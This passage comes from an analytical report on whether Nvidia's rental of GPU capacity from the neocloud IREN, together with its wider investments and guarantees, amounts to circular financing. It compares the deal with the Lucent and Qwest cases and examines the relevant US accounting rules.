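| Vendor financing with shares | The supplier buys shares, and the customer owes no repayment | The supplier and other shareholders, before any lenders |
| Two-way trade | Each company pays for what it receives from the other | Each company, on its own purchases |
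| Backstop | Outside customers pay first, and the supplier pays for capacity left over | The supplier, up to the agreed limit |
| Sale with lease-back | The buyer pays at once, and the seller pays rent for years | The seller during the lease, and the buyer afterward |
| Round-tripping | Two companies pay each other similar amounts at about the same time | Investors and lenders who trusted the reported revenue |

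### How much a supplier can lose

A supplier with a high profit margin can survive customer defaults that would ruin one with a low margin. Suppose a supplier sells a neocloud $100 million of GPUs that cost $25 million to make, which is about Nvidia's ratio. The neocloud finds no customers, and its creditors sell the GPUs for $30 million.

| How the neocloud paid for the GPUs | Supplier's net cash ($ million) | Loss to outside lenders ($ million) |
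|---|---|---|
| Outside lenders provided everything | +75 | 70 |
| Supplier bought $20 million of shares, and lenders provided $80 million | +55 | 50 |
| Supplier lent $100 million | +5 | 0 |
| Outside lenders provided everything, and the supplier pays $80 million under a backstop | −5 | 0 |

In the last row, the supplier also gets computing capacity for its $80 million, and the neocloud may avoid bankruptcy. If the GPUs had cost $60 million to make, the supplier's result would be $35 million worse in every row, and the full loan would leave it $30 million short.

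When chips are scarce, these figures make the supplier's position look better than it is, because it could have sold the same GPUs to a customer who paid in full. They also leave out the sales it would lose later if many neoclouds failed at once.

### Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave, Nebius and OpenAI

Nvidia first invested in CoreWeave in 2023, and in January 2026 it bought another $2 billion of shares at $87.20 each. Nvidia linked the wider collaboration to a goal of building more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. CoreWeave does not have to repay the money, so Nvidia will lose some of it if it sells the shares for less than it paid.

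Nvidia's $2 billion equity investment in CoreWeave was about 6% of the $30–35 billion the company planned to spend in 2026. But lenders usually want a neocloud to pay part of the cost itself, and Nvidia's equity helps cover that part, as Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI*. If lenders fund 80% of a purchase, $2 billion of equity can support $10 billion of spending.

In March 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud that was once part of the Russian internet company Yandex. Nvidia bought a prefunded warrant for about 21 million shares at $94.94 each, which means it pays almost the whole price upfront and can collect the shares later for a tiny extra sum. Nebius aimed to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030.

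IO Fund's *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* linked both neoclouds to circular financing. The term fits these investments because Nvidia provided cash to companies that planned to install large numbers of its GPUs. IREN's agreement looks similar, but Nvidia has only an option to invest in IREN, whereas it bought equity in CoreWeave and Nebius.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Each payment would have followed another gigawatt of deployment, tying the investment directly to Nvidia's sales. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in a larger funding round alongside Amazon and SoftBank.

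The final version of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is still partly circular. OpenAI planned to use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin capacity for training and running models, and cloud companies that rent to OpenAI buy Nvidia's chips with money that OpenAI pays them. But the investment is smaller, no longer follows the gigawatt schedule in the 2025 letter, and came alongside a larger sum from other investors. These changes make it harder to argue that OpenAI could buy Nvidia's chips only because Nvidia paid for them.

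Nvidia's filings do not show how much of its $30 billion investment in OpenAI it has paid. In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to its holdings in private companies, and it had committed another $25 billion to AI model makers, companies that finance infrastructure and other private firms. Either figure could include money for OpenAI.

Nvidia held about $96 billion of shares and similar investments in July, split almost equally between public and private companies. Not all of these companies buy GPUs. Nvidia had gained $23.7 billion on its equity investments in six months, but a fall in demand for AI would reduce its sales and the value of many of these holdings at the same time.

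### The rental from Lambda

The earlier deal most similar to IREN's cloud contract is Nvidia's rental of GPUs from Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia also owns shares. According to press reports from September 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $1.3 billion over four years for 10,000 Nvidia-made GPUs, and another $200 million for 8,000 more over an unspecified period. Nvidia's researchers were to use them.

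Some reports referred to 10,000 servers instead of 10,000 GPUs, but the price suggests that GPUs is correct. Nvidia would pay about $3.71 per GPU-hour for 10,000 GPUs, compared with an estimated $3.23 at IREN. If they were eight-GPU servers, it would pay only 46 cents per GPU-hour, far below market prices at the time.

Lambda had bought the GPUs from Nvidia, so some of Nvidia's sales revenue was going back to Lambda as rent. The deal is circular if that rent helped Lambda pay for the chips or borrow against them, but less clearly so if Lambda already owned them and had other customers waiting.

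The companies did not publish the contract at the time, and Nvidia's filings do not show whether the Lambda rental is still running on the reported terms.

### Promises to take unsold capacity

Nvidia's September 2025 agreement with CoreWeave is a backstop in the strict sense, because Nvidia must buy any data center capacity that CoreWeave does not sell to its own customers. The order has an initial value of $6.3 billion and runs to April 13, 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*, which calls Nvidia a "demand insurer".

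Nvidia pays nothing if CoreWeave sells all the capacity. Otherwise, Nvidia bears the loss but can use the machines for research. Even the full $6.3 billion would be manageable for Nvidia, at about 5% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. CoreWeave benefits before any shortage of customers appears, because Nvidia's commitment reduces the risk that new GPUs will earn nothing.

The agreement may also explain some of the jump in Nvidia's cloud commitments, which rose by $13.4 billion between July and October 2025. The agreement's $6.3 billion would be almost half of that increase, but Nvidia has not confirmed that it counted the backstop in its commitments.

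By July 2026, Nvidia was offering backstops to neoclouds more widely. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) described a take-or-pay commitment, under which Nvidia has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Neoclouds can borrow against this minimum revenue. The backstops appear to be the AI cloud agreements in Nvidia's August filing, worth up to $36 billion at the end of July.

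Under these agreements, Nvidia can also earn a share of the rent outside customers pay, which compensates it for taking the risk, much like an insurer's premium.

SemiAnalysis attributed the backstop program to a shortage of financing. Data center capacity had been the main constraint in 2025 and chip production in early 2026, but by mid-2026 neoclouds were struggling to pay for large clusters. Some could ask customers to prepay the entire cost, so a backstop is most useful to those that could not.

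### Guarantees for buildings

Nvidia also guarantees rent on data centers, so it has to cover the lease if a neocloud stops paying its landlord. The filing calls this support for "land, power, and shell", where the shell is the building before anyone installs the computers.

In July 2026 these guarantees were worth up to $3.5 billion, with terms of five to seven years. The neoclouds had placed $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, enough to cover about a fifth of the maximum loss. Nvidia had also signed $20 billion of leases, lasting about 15 years, for buildings it expects to pass to other companies. Nvidia will be the tenant if no other company takes over the leases.

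The largest guarantee is for OpenAI's data center in Pike County, Ohio, which an affiliate of SB Energy is developing. Nvidia first considered guaranteeing $250 billion (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, 2026). On August 17 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Reuters).

This guarantee covers leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing, or nearly $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts. At the same rate, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

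The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the leases begin. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028, so none of the guarantee was likely to be in force in December 2026. The guarantee covers defined parts of the rent and power bills, and the amount should fall over each 20-year lease. It can end early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating.

If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can limit its loss by taking over the lease, requiring the owner to look for another tenant, or starting a sale, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*. It can also delay a decision for up to a year while it covers the project's costs. OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

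The arrangement is circular because Nvidia's credit helps OpenAI obtain a site that must use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. However, Nvidia provides no cash upfront and does not guarantee payment for the chips themselves.

Nvidia is also trying to bring in other companies' money. In August it joined six financial institutions to launch financing platforms that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). A loan from one of these platforms would be circular if Nvidia supplied some of the capital or promised to cover losses, but not merely because the borrower bought Nvidia's GPUs. In July, Nvidia had $3.3 billion invested in infrastructure financiers, and it could lose at most $4.7 billion on those it had to assess separately.

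### The size of Nvidia's commitments

In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* added up much of this support. Parekh breaks the total into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest in AI cloud providers.

The $164.5 billion matches the sum of four items in Nvidia's August filing:

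| Commitment | Maximum ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site | 105.0 |
| AI cloud agreements | 36.0 |
| Leases Nvidia expects to pass to others | 20.0 |
| Rent guarantees for neoclouds | 3.5 |
| Total | 164.5 |

The headline is slightly misleading because almost two-thirds of the commitments support OpenAI, which is not a neocloud. The $164.5 billion total also excludes the $29 billion that Nvidia has agreed to pay for research computing. The IREN contract is probably part of that $29 billion, and so not part of the total.

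Other technology companies provide similar guarantees. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven companies, including Nvidia (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Most of this is not support for customers. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found $115 billion of guarantees for other companies, about 4%. Alphabet had the most, at $51.4 billion, while Nvidia had $3.5 billion. Adding the Ohio guarantee, which came after the period covered, would raise total guarantees for other companies to $220 billion and Nvidia's share of them from 3% to about half.

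These are maximum amounts, and Nvidia would owe them all only if many customers failed. But the neoclouds were already under pressure in October 2026. Parekh reported that CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN shares fell 15–20% in a week and that CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15%. Nvidia was also discussing support for Firmus, an AI cloud company whose attempt to list on the stock market had failed, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*.

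### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

AMD used its own shares to attract a customer. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly 10% of the company, for one cent each. The warrants vest in stages as OpenAI deploys the GPUs and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The last stage requires a share price of $600, which would make all 160 million shares worth $96 billion.

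OpenAI could sell vested shares and use the money to pay for AMD's chips. AMD would then be helping to fund its own sales, although the cash would come from whoever bought the shares. The new shares would also dilute AMD's existing shareholders. If demand for AI failed, OpenAI would deploy fewer GPUs and many of the warrants would never vest. AMD would lose sales but would not be left with an unpaid loan.

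The AMD warrants work like a discount for the GPU buyer. In the IREN deal, value goes from the buyer to the seller, because the share right is a cost to IREN's shareholders.

### Lucent's loans to its customers

Lucent, AT&T's former equipment business, used vendor financing to sell to new phone and internet companies in the late 1990s. By the end of its 2000 fiscal year, it had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees for customers. That was more than a quarter of its revenue, which was about $29 billion excluding businesses it later separated.

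Many of these customers lost money and depended on investors for cash. When telecom shares fell and lenders withdrew, customers stopped buying equipment and repaying their loans at about the same time. Lucent set aside roughly $2 billion for bad customer debts in fiscal 2001. Its revenue fell to about $12 billion by fiscal 2002.

One of Lucent's borrowers was Winstar, which used radio links to provide phone and internet service to office buildings. Lucent had agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. US courts later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need, so that Lucent could report more revenue. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. In 2009 an appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million it had received from Winstar a few months before the bankruptcy.

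Lending to customers did not cause these losses by itself. Lucent's borrowers all depended on continued interest from the same investors, and Lucent had too little cash to absorb their defaults. It also used its position as Winstar's lender to bring sales forward, which made customer demand look stronger than it was.

Nvidia's commitments are larger relative to revenue than Lucent's were. The $164.5 billion equals about 45% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to October 2026, or 16% without the Ohio guarantee, and Nvidia has equity investments as well. But most of Lucent's support was lending to customers, while much of Nvidia's is a promise it may never have to keep. Nvidia is also very profitable, whereas Lucent was running short of cash.

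The Federal Reserve made a similar comparison for the whole industry. It expected AI investment to grow faster than telecom investment did in the 1990s, but noted that the largest cloud companies could pay for much of it from their own cash flow. Neoclouds have much less cash flow and are closer to Lucent's customers in this respect.

### The capacity swaps of Global Crossing and Qwest

Global Crossing and Qwest owned long-distance fiber networks, and by 2001 the industry had built far more capacity than customers wanted. Each company sold other carriers long-term rights to use part of its network and bought similar rights from them. The two also traded with each other.

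Suppose two carriers each sell the other 20 years of capacity for $100 million. The payments cancel out, so neither gains any cash. But if each reports its sale as revenue immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each shows $100 million of revenue and $5 million of expense in the first year, for an apparent profit of $95 million.

Some swaps had a real purpose, since a carrier might need a route another carrier owned. But the companies also used them to reach revenue targets when outside customers were scarce. Qwest said in 2002 that it would reverse about $950 million of revenue from swaps in 2000 and 2001. Two years later it paid a $250 million penalty to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission case alleging that it had improperly reported $3.8 billion of revenue, some of it from sales other than swaps.

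Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. The swaps helped to hide how little cash was coming in to repay that debt, though they did not create it. A carrier could report growing sales while its network stayed half empty, and investors who relied on those reports bore much of the loss.

### Where the cloud contract fits

Nvidia has agreed to buy cloud computing from IREN over five years, and it also supplies the chips. The contract most resembles the Lambda rental. It is not vendor financing in the usual sense, because Nvidia is paying for a service rather than providing a loan, an investment or a guarantee.

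The IREN contract fits the definition of circular financing. If IREN borrows against Nvidia's future rent, as it is trying to do, Nvidia's credit will help fund purchases of Nvidia's chips, even if Nvidia's cash arrives only after the service starts. The contract could also be ordinary two-way trade, if Nvidia needs the computing and pays a fair price for it.

On the terms IREN has described, Nvidia is the first customer for this capacity, so the contract is not a backstop like Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave, under which Nvidia pays only for capacity that other customers don't take. That would change if IREN had the right to take the GPUs back.

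A sale-leaseback is a closer comparison, but companies usually use one to raise cash, and Nvidia had no reason to raise money this way. It will receive less than $1.6 billion for the hardware and pay $3.4 billion in rent. After subtracting running costs and the use of the building from the rent, this would be like borrowing $1.6 billion at 14–20% a year, whereas Nvidia sold five-year notes in June 2026 at about 4.6%.

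The known terms don't resemble round-tripping either, because Nvidia is due to receive a real service and the payments differ in size and come years apart. The comparison would be stronger if the GPUs sat idle and Nvidia had no use for them.

If outside demand for computing collapsed, Nvidia would still owe IREN rent for five years, subject to any exit terms. After that, IREN would bear any shortfall in what the GPUs earned.

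### Where the share right fits

The share right has not yet financed any of IREN's purchases, so it differs from Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave and Nebius.

Nvidia probably counts its right to buy up to $2.1 billion of IREN shares among the warrants it received from public companies in the quarter to July 2026. It valued all of those warrants together at $824 million on July 26, and could use them to buy up to $4.8 billion of shares.

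If outside demand fails, Nvidia loses only the value of its option to buy IREN shares, and IREN gets no money from it. If Nvidia exercises the option, IREN could spend the money on more Nvidia GPUs, which would make the option circular financing too.

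## Does the IREN deal show Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Critics of circular financing say that Nvidia's sales look stronger than they are because Nvidia helps its customers pay. Applied to IREN, their argument has five premises:

1. Nvidia gives IREN money or credit.
2. IREN spends it on Nvidia chips.
3. IREN would not otherwise have bought those chips.
4. Nvidia's reported sales therefore overstate outside demand.
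5. The amounts are large enough to matter.

Nvidia's promise to pay rent helps IREN buy Nvidia chips. But IREN could probably have found another customer to rent them, and the sums are tiny for Nvidia. The argument that Nvidia is paying for its own sales is stronger when applied to all of its support for customers combined.

### The critics and Nvidia's replies

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, made one of the best-known versions of the charge. He wrote in November 2025 that true end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding almost all of the customers. End demand here means spending by the people and businesses that use AI, not by the companies that build data centers for them.

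A month earlier, Jim Chanos, a short seller who bet against Enron before it collapsed, had made a similar point. He asked why sellers kept subsidizing their buyers if demand for computing was unlimited.

The technology writer Ed Zitron goes further in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)*. He describes Nvidia's strategy as either persuading the world's largest companies to spend $100 billion a year or "artificially inflating its revenues", and says Nvidia funds most of its biggest customers. But he also says 50–60% of Nvidia's GPU sales go to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta, which don't need Nvidia's money. His claim is more plausible for the AI developers that rent computing from those companies, such as OpenAI, in which Nvidia has invested.

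None of this criticism is specifically about IREN. Burry and Chanos made their comments before the cloud contract existed, and Zitron writes about Nvidia's customers in general.

Nvidia's reply has changed as its support has grown. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, it said it did not rely on vendor financing to increase revenue and that the companies it had invested in earned most of their revenue from sources other than Nvidia. Nvidia had spent $1.2 billion, about 1% of its revenue, on shares and similar investments in the six months to July 2025. In the same period of 2026, it spent $42.4 billion, or 24%.

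By August 2026, Colette Kress had stopped playing down the amounts. "We recognize the scale of this support," she told investors, according to Fortune (2026), and she acknowledged that some people would call it circular financing. She argued that the leading AI laboratories had plenty of customers and that only a shortage of computing was limiting their growth. She was mainly defending the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site, but her argument also applies to Chanos's criticism. Nvidia's position is that its buyers have enough demand but too little credit, so it makes sense for a supplier with good credit to use it to support them.

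That would explain why a seller subsidizes buyers in a shortage, but only if lenders are too cautious about these companies. If their caution is justified, Nvidia is taking on risks that others were right to turn down.

### Money or credit from Nvidia

Nvidia had probably paid IREN little or nothing by the end of June 2026. But IREN is trying to borrow against Nvidia's future rent payments, and a firm promise to pay is almost as useful as cash for getting a loan.

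Whether Nvidia's rental counts as circular financing depends partly on the definition. Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026) defines it as a chipmaker or large cloud company buying shares in a customer or extending credit to it. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes paying the other company for a product. The rental clearly meets DW's definition, but it meets Capacity's only if a promise to pay rent counts as credit.

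A defender of the deal could object that every reliable customer provides credit in this sense. Microsoft's contract supports a $3.6 billion loan to IREN, more than twice what Nvidia's is likely to support, and nobody accuses Microsoft of financing Nvidia's sales. This is a good objection from the lenders' point of view, because they can treat the two contracts in much the same way. But Nvidia has a motive for signing that Microsoft lacks, since Nvidia earns revenue from every GPU IREN buys, while Microsoft gains nothing when IREN buys more than it needs.

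### Where the money goes

IREN tied its $1.6 billion Dell order to the Nvidia contract in its own filing, so there is little doubt about what the order is for. The timing of the payments is less favorable to the critics, because IREN has to pay for the hardware before it receives most of the rent. The first money to reach Nvidia therefore comes from IREN's shareholders, noteholders and lenders.

The table shows how the cash would move if Nvidia's products make up $1.2 billion of the hardware bill, the same assumption used earlier to calculate the cost of owning. It also assumes that Nvidia prepays nothing and that the GPUs enter service evenly over the first half of 2027.

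| Period | Nvidia receives for chips ($ billion) | Nvidia pays IREN ($ billion) | Nvidia's running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, when the companies signed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliveries, mid-2026 to early 2027 | 1.20 | 0 | +1.20 |
| 2027 | 0 | 0.51 | +0.69 |
| 2028 | 0 | 0.68 | +0.01 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0.68 | −0.67 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0.68 | −1.35 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0.68 | −2.03 |
| 2032 | 0 | 0.17 | −2.20 |
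| Total | 1.20 | 3.40 | −2.20 |

By the end of 2028, Nvidia will have paid IREN about as much as it received for the chips. By the end of the contract, it will have paid $2.2 billion more than it received, or $2.5 billion more including the cost of making the chips. If Nvidia's products made up only $1.0 billion of the order, the gap before production costs would be $2.4 billion.

So only about 35 cents of each dollar Nvidia pays matches a sale of its own products. The rest covers other hardware, the building, electricity, staff, interest and IREN's profit. If the computing were worthless to Nvidia, it would be spending almost three dollars to inflate its revenue by one. That high cost is good evidence that Nvidia wants the computing.

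A large prepayment would make the deal look more circular, though it would not change the total. For example, if Nvidia paid $0.8 billion before delivery, its own cash could cover half of the hardware bill.

Nvidia's reported profit follows a similar pattern. Nvidia records the chip sale when it delivers the chips to Dell or a manufacturer working for Dell, and it records the rent as a research cost over the following years. On these assumptions, it would report a gross profit of about $0.9 billion on the chips, mostly by early 2027. The total rent recorded would not match that profit until the summer of 2028.

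A critic could reasonably say that this makes Nvidia's results look better while the business is growing. But Nvidia can't keep the benefit for long just by repeating the deal. Suppose it signed one identical contract a year, with full rent starting the year after each sale. In the third year, it would earn $0.9 billion on new chips and pay $1.36 billion in rent on the first two contracts. To keep earning more than it paid in rent, it would have to make each year's deals much larger than the last.

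### Would IREN have bought the chips anyway?

IREN says it has sold out its 2026 capacity, which suggests that another customer would have rented the halls Nvidia chose. But when Nvidia signed in May, IREN still had no contracts for about a third of its ARR target for the year.

IREN filled that gap within four months. Later customers agreed to higher prices, and many took air-cooled GPUs at Childress, like those Nvidia is renting. Without Nvidia, IREN would probably have bought a similar number of GPUs for that site, though perhaps a few months later.

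Critics have a better case if they focus on how IREN funds its spending. In November, IREN still had to find $6 billion for its spending plan. A loan of roughly $1.44 billion against Nvidia's rent could therefore pay for GPUs that IREN would otherwise have had to postpone.

But this shows that Nvidia increased IREN's purchases only if Nvidia's contract brings in more money than the customer it displaced would have. IREN's recent customers have agreed to prepay about half the cost of their GPUs, and in one case about 90%. IREN could also borrow against the rest. Such a customer might have paid a higher rent and helped IREN buy just as many chips as Nvidia's contract did.

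Even if IREN had bought fewer chips, Nvidia would probably have sold them to another company, because it was short of supply. The contract may therefore have affected who bought the chips more than how many Nvidia sold. That could change if the shortage ends before IREN finishes building, since a customer that already has financing would then be much more valuable to Nvidia.

### Demand behind IREN's other customers

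Burry doubts that IREN's customers have enough paying users of their own, and the evidence that IREN has plenty of customers doesn't resolve that doubt. Nearly half of IREN's backlog comes from Microsoft, which can pay whether or not it makes money on the GPUs. Much of the rest comes from AI developers and laboratories that IREN has not named, so outsiders can't check whether Nvidia has invested in them.

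The companies' prepayments show that they have cash now, but are much weaker evidence that they will still be buying computing in 2030. A startup can prepay with money it has just raised from investors, and it will need to raise more if its sales don't grow.

Kress said in August that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and that startups spend roughly 70% of such funding on compute (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, startups would spend about $280 billion of it on compute. Nvidia's data center revenue in the six months to July was $164 billion.

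These figures weaken the claim that Nvidia is funding almost all of its customers. Nvidia added a net $31 billion to its investments in private companies over about the same period. Even if all of that were venture funding for AI, it would be less than 8% of the total. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet also invest in AI companies that buy their cloud services, so the share from suppliers as a group is larger.

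But Kress's figures also support part of Burry's argument. Venture funding comes from investors who hope for future sales, not from people using AI. If startups depend on it for most of their computing bills, demand could fall quickly when investors lose confidence, as it did among Lucent's customers in 2001.

Demand from the largest technology companies is more secure. IO Fund counted about $122 billion in neocloud commitments from Microsoft and Meta as of June 2026. It said they rent partly because neoclouds can install new GPUs quickly, and also because renting spreads the cost over several years and keeps it out of capital spending. Microsoft and Meta would be using the computers whichever reason applies, but a customer that rents to limit its capital spending may be quick to leave when its contract ends.

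Nvidia attributes the growth in its sales outside the largest cloud companies to AI startups, ordinary businesses, governments and large cloud companies that rent from neoclouds. Zitron doubts that government-backed projects account for much of this growth, saying he can't find convincing evidence of large ones. Nvidia doesn't give separate revenue figures for these groups, so neither view is easy to test.

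OpenAI's role is also hard to measure. In its August filing, Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses for itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. If that company is OpenAI, some of the demand behind Nvidia's sales to Microsoft, CoreWeave and others comes from a business in which Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion.

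Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, is more optimistic, telling DW that "genuine demand and real economic value creation" appeared to support the investment cycle, even if some companies failed. IREN's recent price increases are consistent with that, since customers would be unlikely to accept them if computing were plentiful. But the increases reflect demand from the companies that rent GPUs, and in a few years that demand could turn out to exceed what those companies' own users will pay for.

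### Sales and outside demand

In one narrow sense, the IREN deal makes Nvidia's sales overstate outside demand. Nvidia's researchers would be the final users of the 24,000 GPUs whether Nvidia kept them or rented them. If Nvidia had kept them and installed them in its own data center, it would have recorded no revenue from them. Because it rents them from IREN, it records about $1.2 billion.

Even if the rent is fair, an analyst estimating how much computing other customers want should subtract the chips that Nvidia rents back.

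The adjustment is probably small for Nvidia as a whole. As of July 2026, it had agreed to pay $29 billion for research computing. If 35% of that matched sales of its own products, as estimated for IREN, those sales would total about $10 billion, spread over several years. Nvidia's revenue in the year to October 2026 was about $360 billion. Including the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements would raise those sales to about $23 billion, but only if outside customers took none of that capacity.

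The 35% could be wrong for other contracts, particularly older ones. Even at 70%, the two groups together would correspond to about $46 billion in sales, or 13% of one year's revenue.

During a chip shortage, subtracting the chips sold to IREN would understate demand, because other buyers are waiting to buy them. Counting those chips starts to overstate demand significantly when supply catches up and Nvidia rents capacity that no outside buyer wants.

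### Accounting for payments to a customer

Nvidia and IREN both report revenue under the US standard ASC 606, which treats a payment to a customer as a discount unless the company is paying a fair price for a separate good or service. This rule could reduce IREN's revenue because of the share right, and it also applies to the rent Nvidia pays IREN.

Suppose a supplier sells chips for $100 and pays the buyer $60 for computing worth $50. The supplier should record $90 of revenue and $50 of computing costs. If it can't reasonably estimate what the computing is worth, it has to subtract the whole $60 and report $40 of revenue.

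Nvidia's staff will use IREN's service for their own research, and many other companies sell similar services, so the contract should qualify for the exception. It is harder to judge whether $3.4 billion is a fair price.

The available figures suggest that Nvidia is paying the market price, or close to it, but they can't rule out a premium of 10–15% over the May market price. Such a premium would total roughly $310–440 million over five years. Nvidia would have to subtract it from its chip revenue, reducing the $1.2 billion from this sale by 26–37%. The reduction would be large for one sale, but less than 0.4% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter.

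Nvidia also received the share right, which was probably worth at least $500 million in May. If the right was part of what IREN gave in return for the rent, Nvidia may not have overpaid.

The rule could still apply even though IREN buys through Dell, because it also covers payments to companies that buy the supplier's goods from its direct customer. This prevents a supplier from hiding a discount by paying it to its customer's customer. But Dell sells IREN complete servers, in which Nvidia's chips are only one component, so accountants would have to judge whether IREN is buying Nvidia's goods or a different product made by Dell. Nvidia's own term for such buyers, "indirect customers", suggests that IREN is buying Nvidia's goods.

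Accountants applying this rule look at the price and the service, not the motive. Nvidia could have signed mainly to help IREN borrow and still be right to report the full chip sale, as long as it pays a fair price for computing it can use. Correct accounts therefore wouldn't prove the critics wrong about Nvidia's motives.

### Selling chips and renting them back

The US lease standard, ASC 842, has separate rules for when a company sells an asset and then leases it back. The transaction doesn't count as a sale if the seller in effect keeps the asset. This can happen if the seller has a right to buy the asset back, with some exceptions. It can also happen if the lease lasts for most of the asset's life or the payments add up to nearly all of its value.

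Many companies use 75% of the remaining life and 90% of the value as thresholds. If a transaction fails the test, the seller keeps the asset on its books and treats the cash it received as a loan.

If Nvidia had sold the hardware directly to IREN and leased it back on the known terms, the deal would probably have failed the accounting test for a sale. The lease looks too long, because five years is 83% of the GPUs' lives if they last six years. The payments also look too high. After subtracting the running and building costs estimated earlier, about $2.5 billion of the rent is left for the hardware. At Nvidia's 4.7% discount rate, that is worth about $2.2 billion at the start of the service, compared with a hardware cost of $1.6 billion. The present value of the payments would exceed the 90% threshold even if only about half of the rent were for the hardware.

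One reason the rules may not apply is that the cloud contract may not be a lease. A lease gives the customer control over particular machines for a set period. If IREN can replace the machines with others when it suits IREN, or decides how they are used, Nvidia is buying a service. IREN's role in running the software suggests a service, but a customer that has whole halls to itself and chooses all the work the machines do might still have a lease.

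The other reason is that IREN buys its servers from Dell. Nvidia therefore sells nothing directly to the company it rents from, and the system it rents includes more than the chips it sold. Dell also takes the risk that IREN won't pay.

Dell's involvement matters more under the lease rules than under the rule on payments to customers, because the lease rules are written for a buyer that leases the same asset back to the seller. Accountants would still have to consider the substance of the deal if the companies had arranged the chip sale, the Dell order and the rental as one transaction. The Dell order is clearly connected to the Nvidia contract, but that alone doesn't show that Dell was acting on Nvidia's behalf.

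If Nvidia had to reverse the sale, it would lose about $1.2 billion of revenue, or 1% of one quarter's total. The reversal would matter more as a precedent for Nvidia's other rentals.

### What Nvidia discloses

Nvidia reports its cloud service agreements separately from its data center leases, which suggests that it treats rentals like IREN's as services. In its quarterly notes on revenue and commitments, Nvidia doesn't disclose how much it sells to companies it also rents from, or how much revenue, if any, it has subtracted because it paid a customer more than fair value. Investors therefore have to trust Nvidia and its auditor to apply the fair value test correctly.

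Nvidia said in August that it had received warrants on public companies' shares that quarter, with terms of three to five years, and had "substantially deferred" the corresponding benefit. This means it recorded the warrants as an asset but put off recording most of the gain. If its right to buy IREN shares is among them, Nvidia might later treat the gain as extra payment for chips, which would raise its revenue, or as a discount on the rent, which would lower its research costs. Nvidia has not said which treatment it would use.

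Nvidia's figures also show that customers are taking longer to pay. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) calculated that the average time rose from 45 to 60 days, and unpaid bills reached $63 billion in July. Nvidia attributed this to the longer payment terms it gives some investment-grade customers. IREN is unlikely to be one of them, because it buys through Dell.

Nvidia is giving more credit to some customers, but others pay early. It received $15.6 billion in customer advances in the six months to July, about twice as much as a year earlier, so many buyers evidently don't need its help.

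### How much the amounts matter

Nvidia will pay IREN an average of $680 million a year in rent, or $170 million a quarter. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion of revenue for the quarter to October 2026.

| | IREN contract ($ billion) | Nvidia total ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly rent and Nvidia's quarterly revenue | 0.17 | 115.8 | 0.15% |
| One-time chip sales and Nvidia's quarterly revenue | 1.2 | 115.8 | 1.0% |
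| Whole contract and Nvidia's support and cloud commitments | 3.4 | About 200 | 1.7% |

So the IREN deal alone can't distort Nvidia's results much. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than eight times what it will pay IREN over five years.

The $200 billion in the last row combines the $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments described earlier, $29 billion for research computing, and about $7 billion of investments in AI cloud companies. The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site is more than half of the total. Without it, the total is about $95 billion, and the IREN contract is 3.6% of that.

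Including all of Nvidia's other equity investments would raise the total to about $317 billion, or almost 90% of a year's revenue. That figure overstates Nvidia's support for customers, because some of the companies it has invested in don't buy GPUs. It also combines shares Nvidia already owns with rent it will owe and guarantees it may never have to pay.

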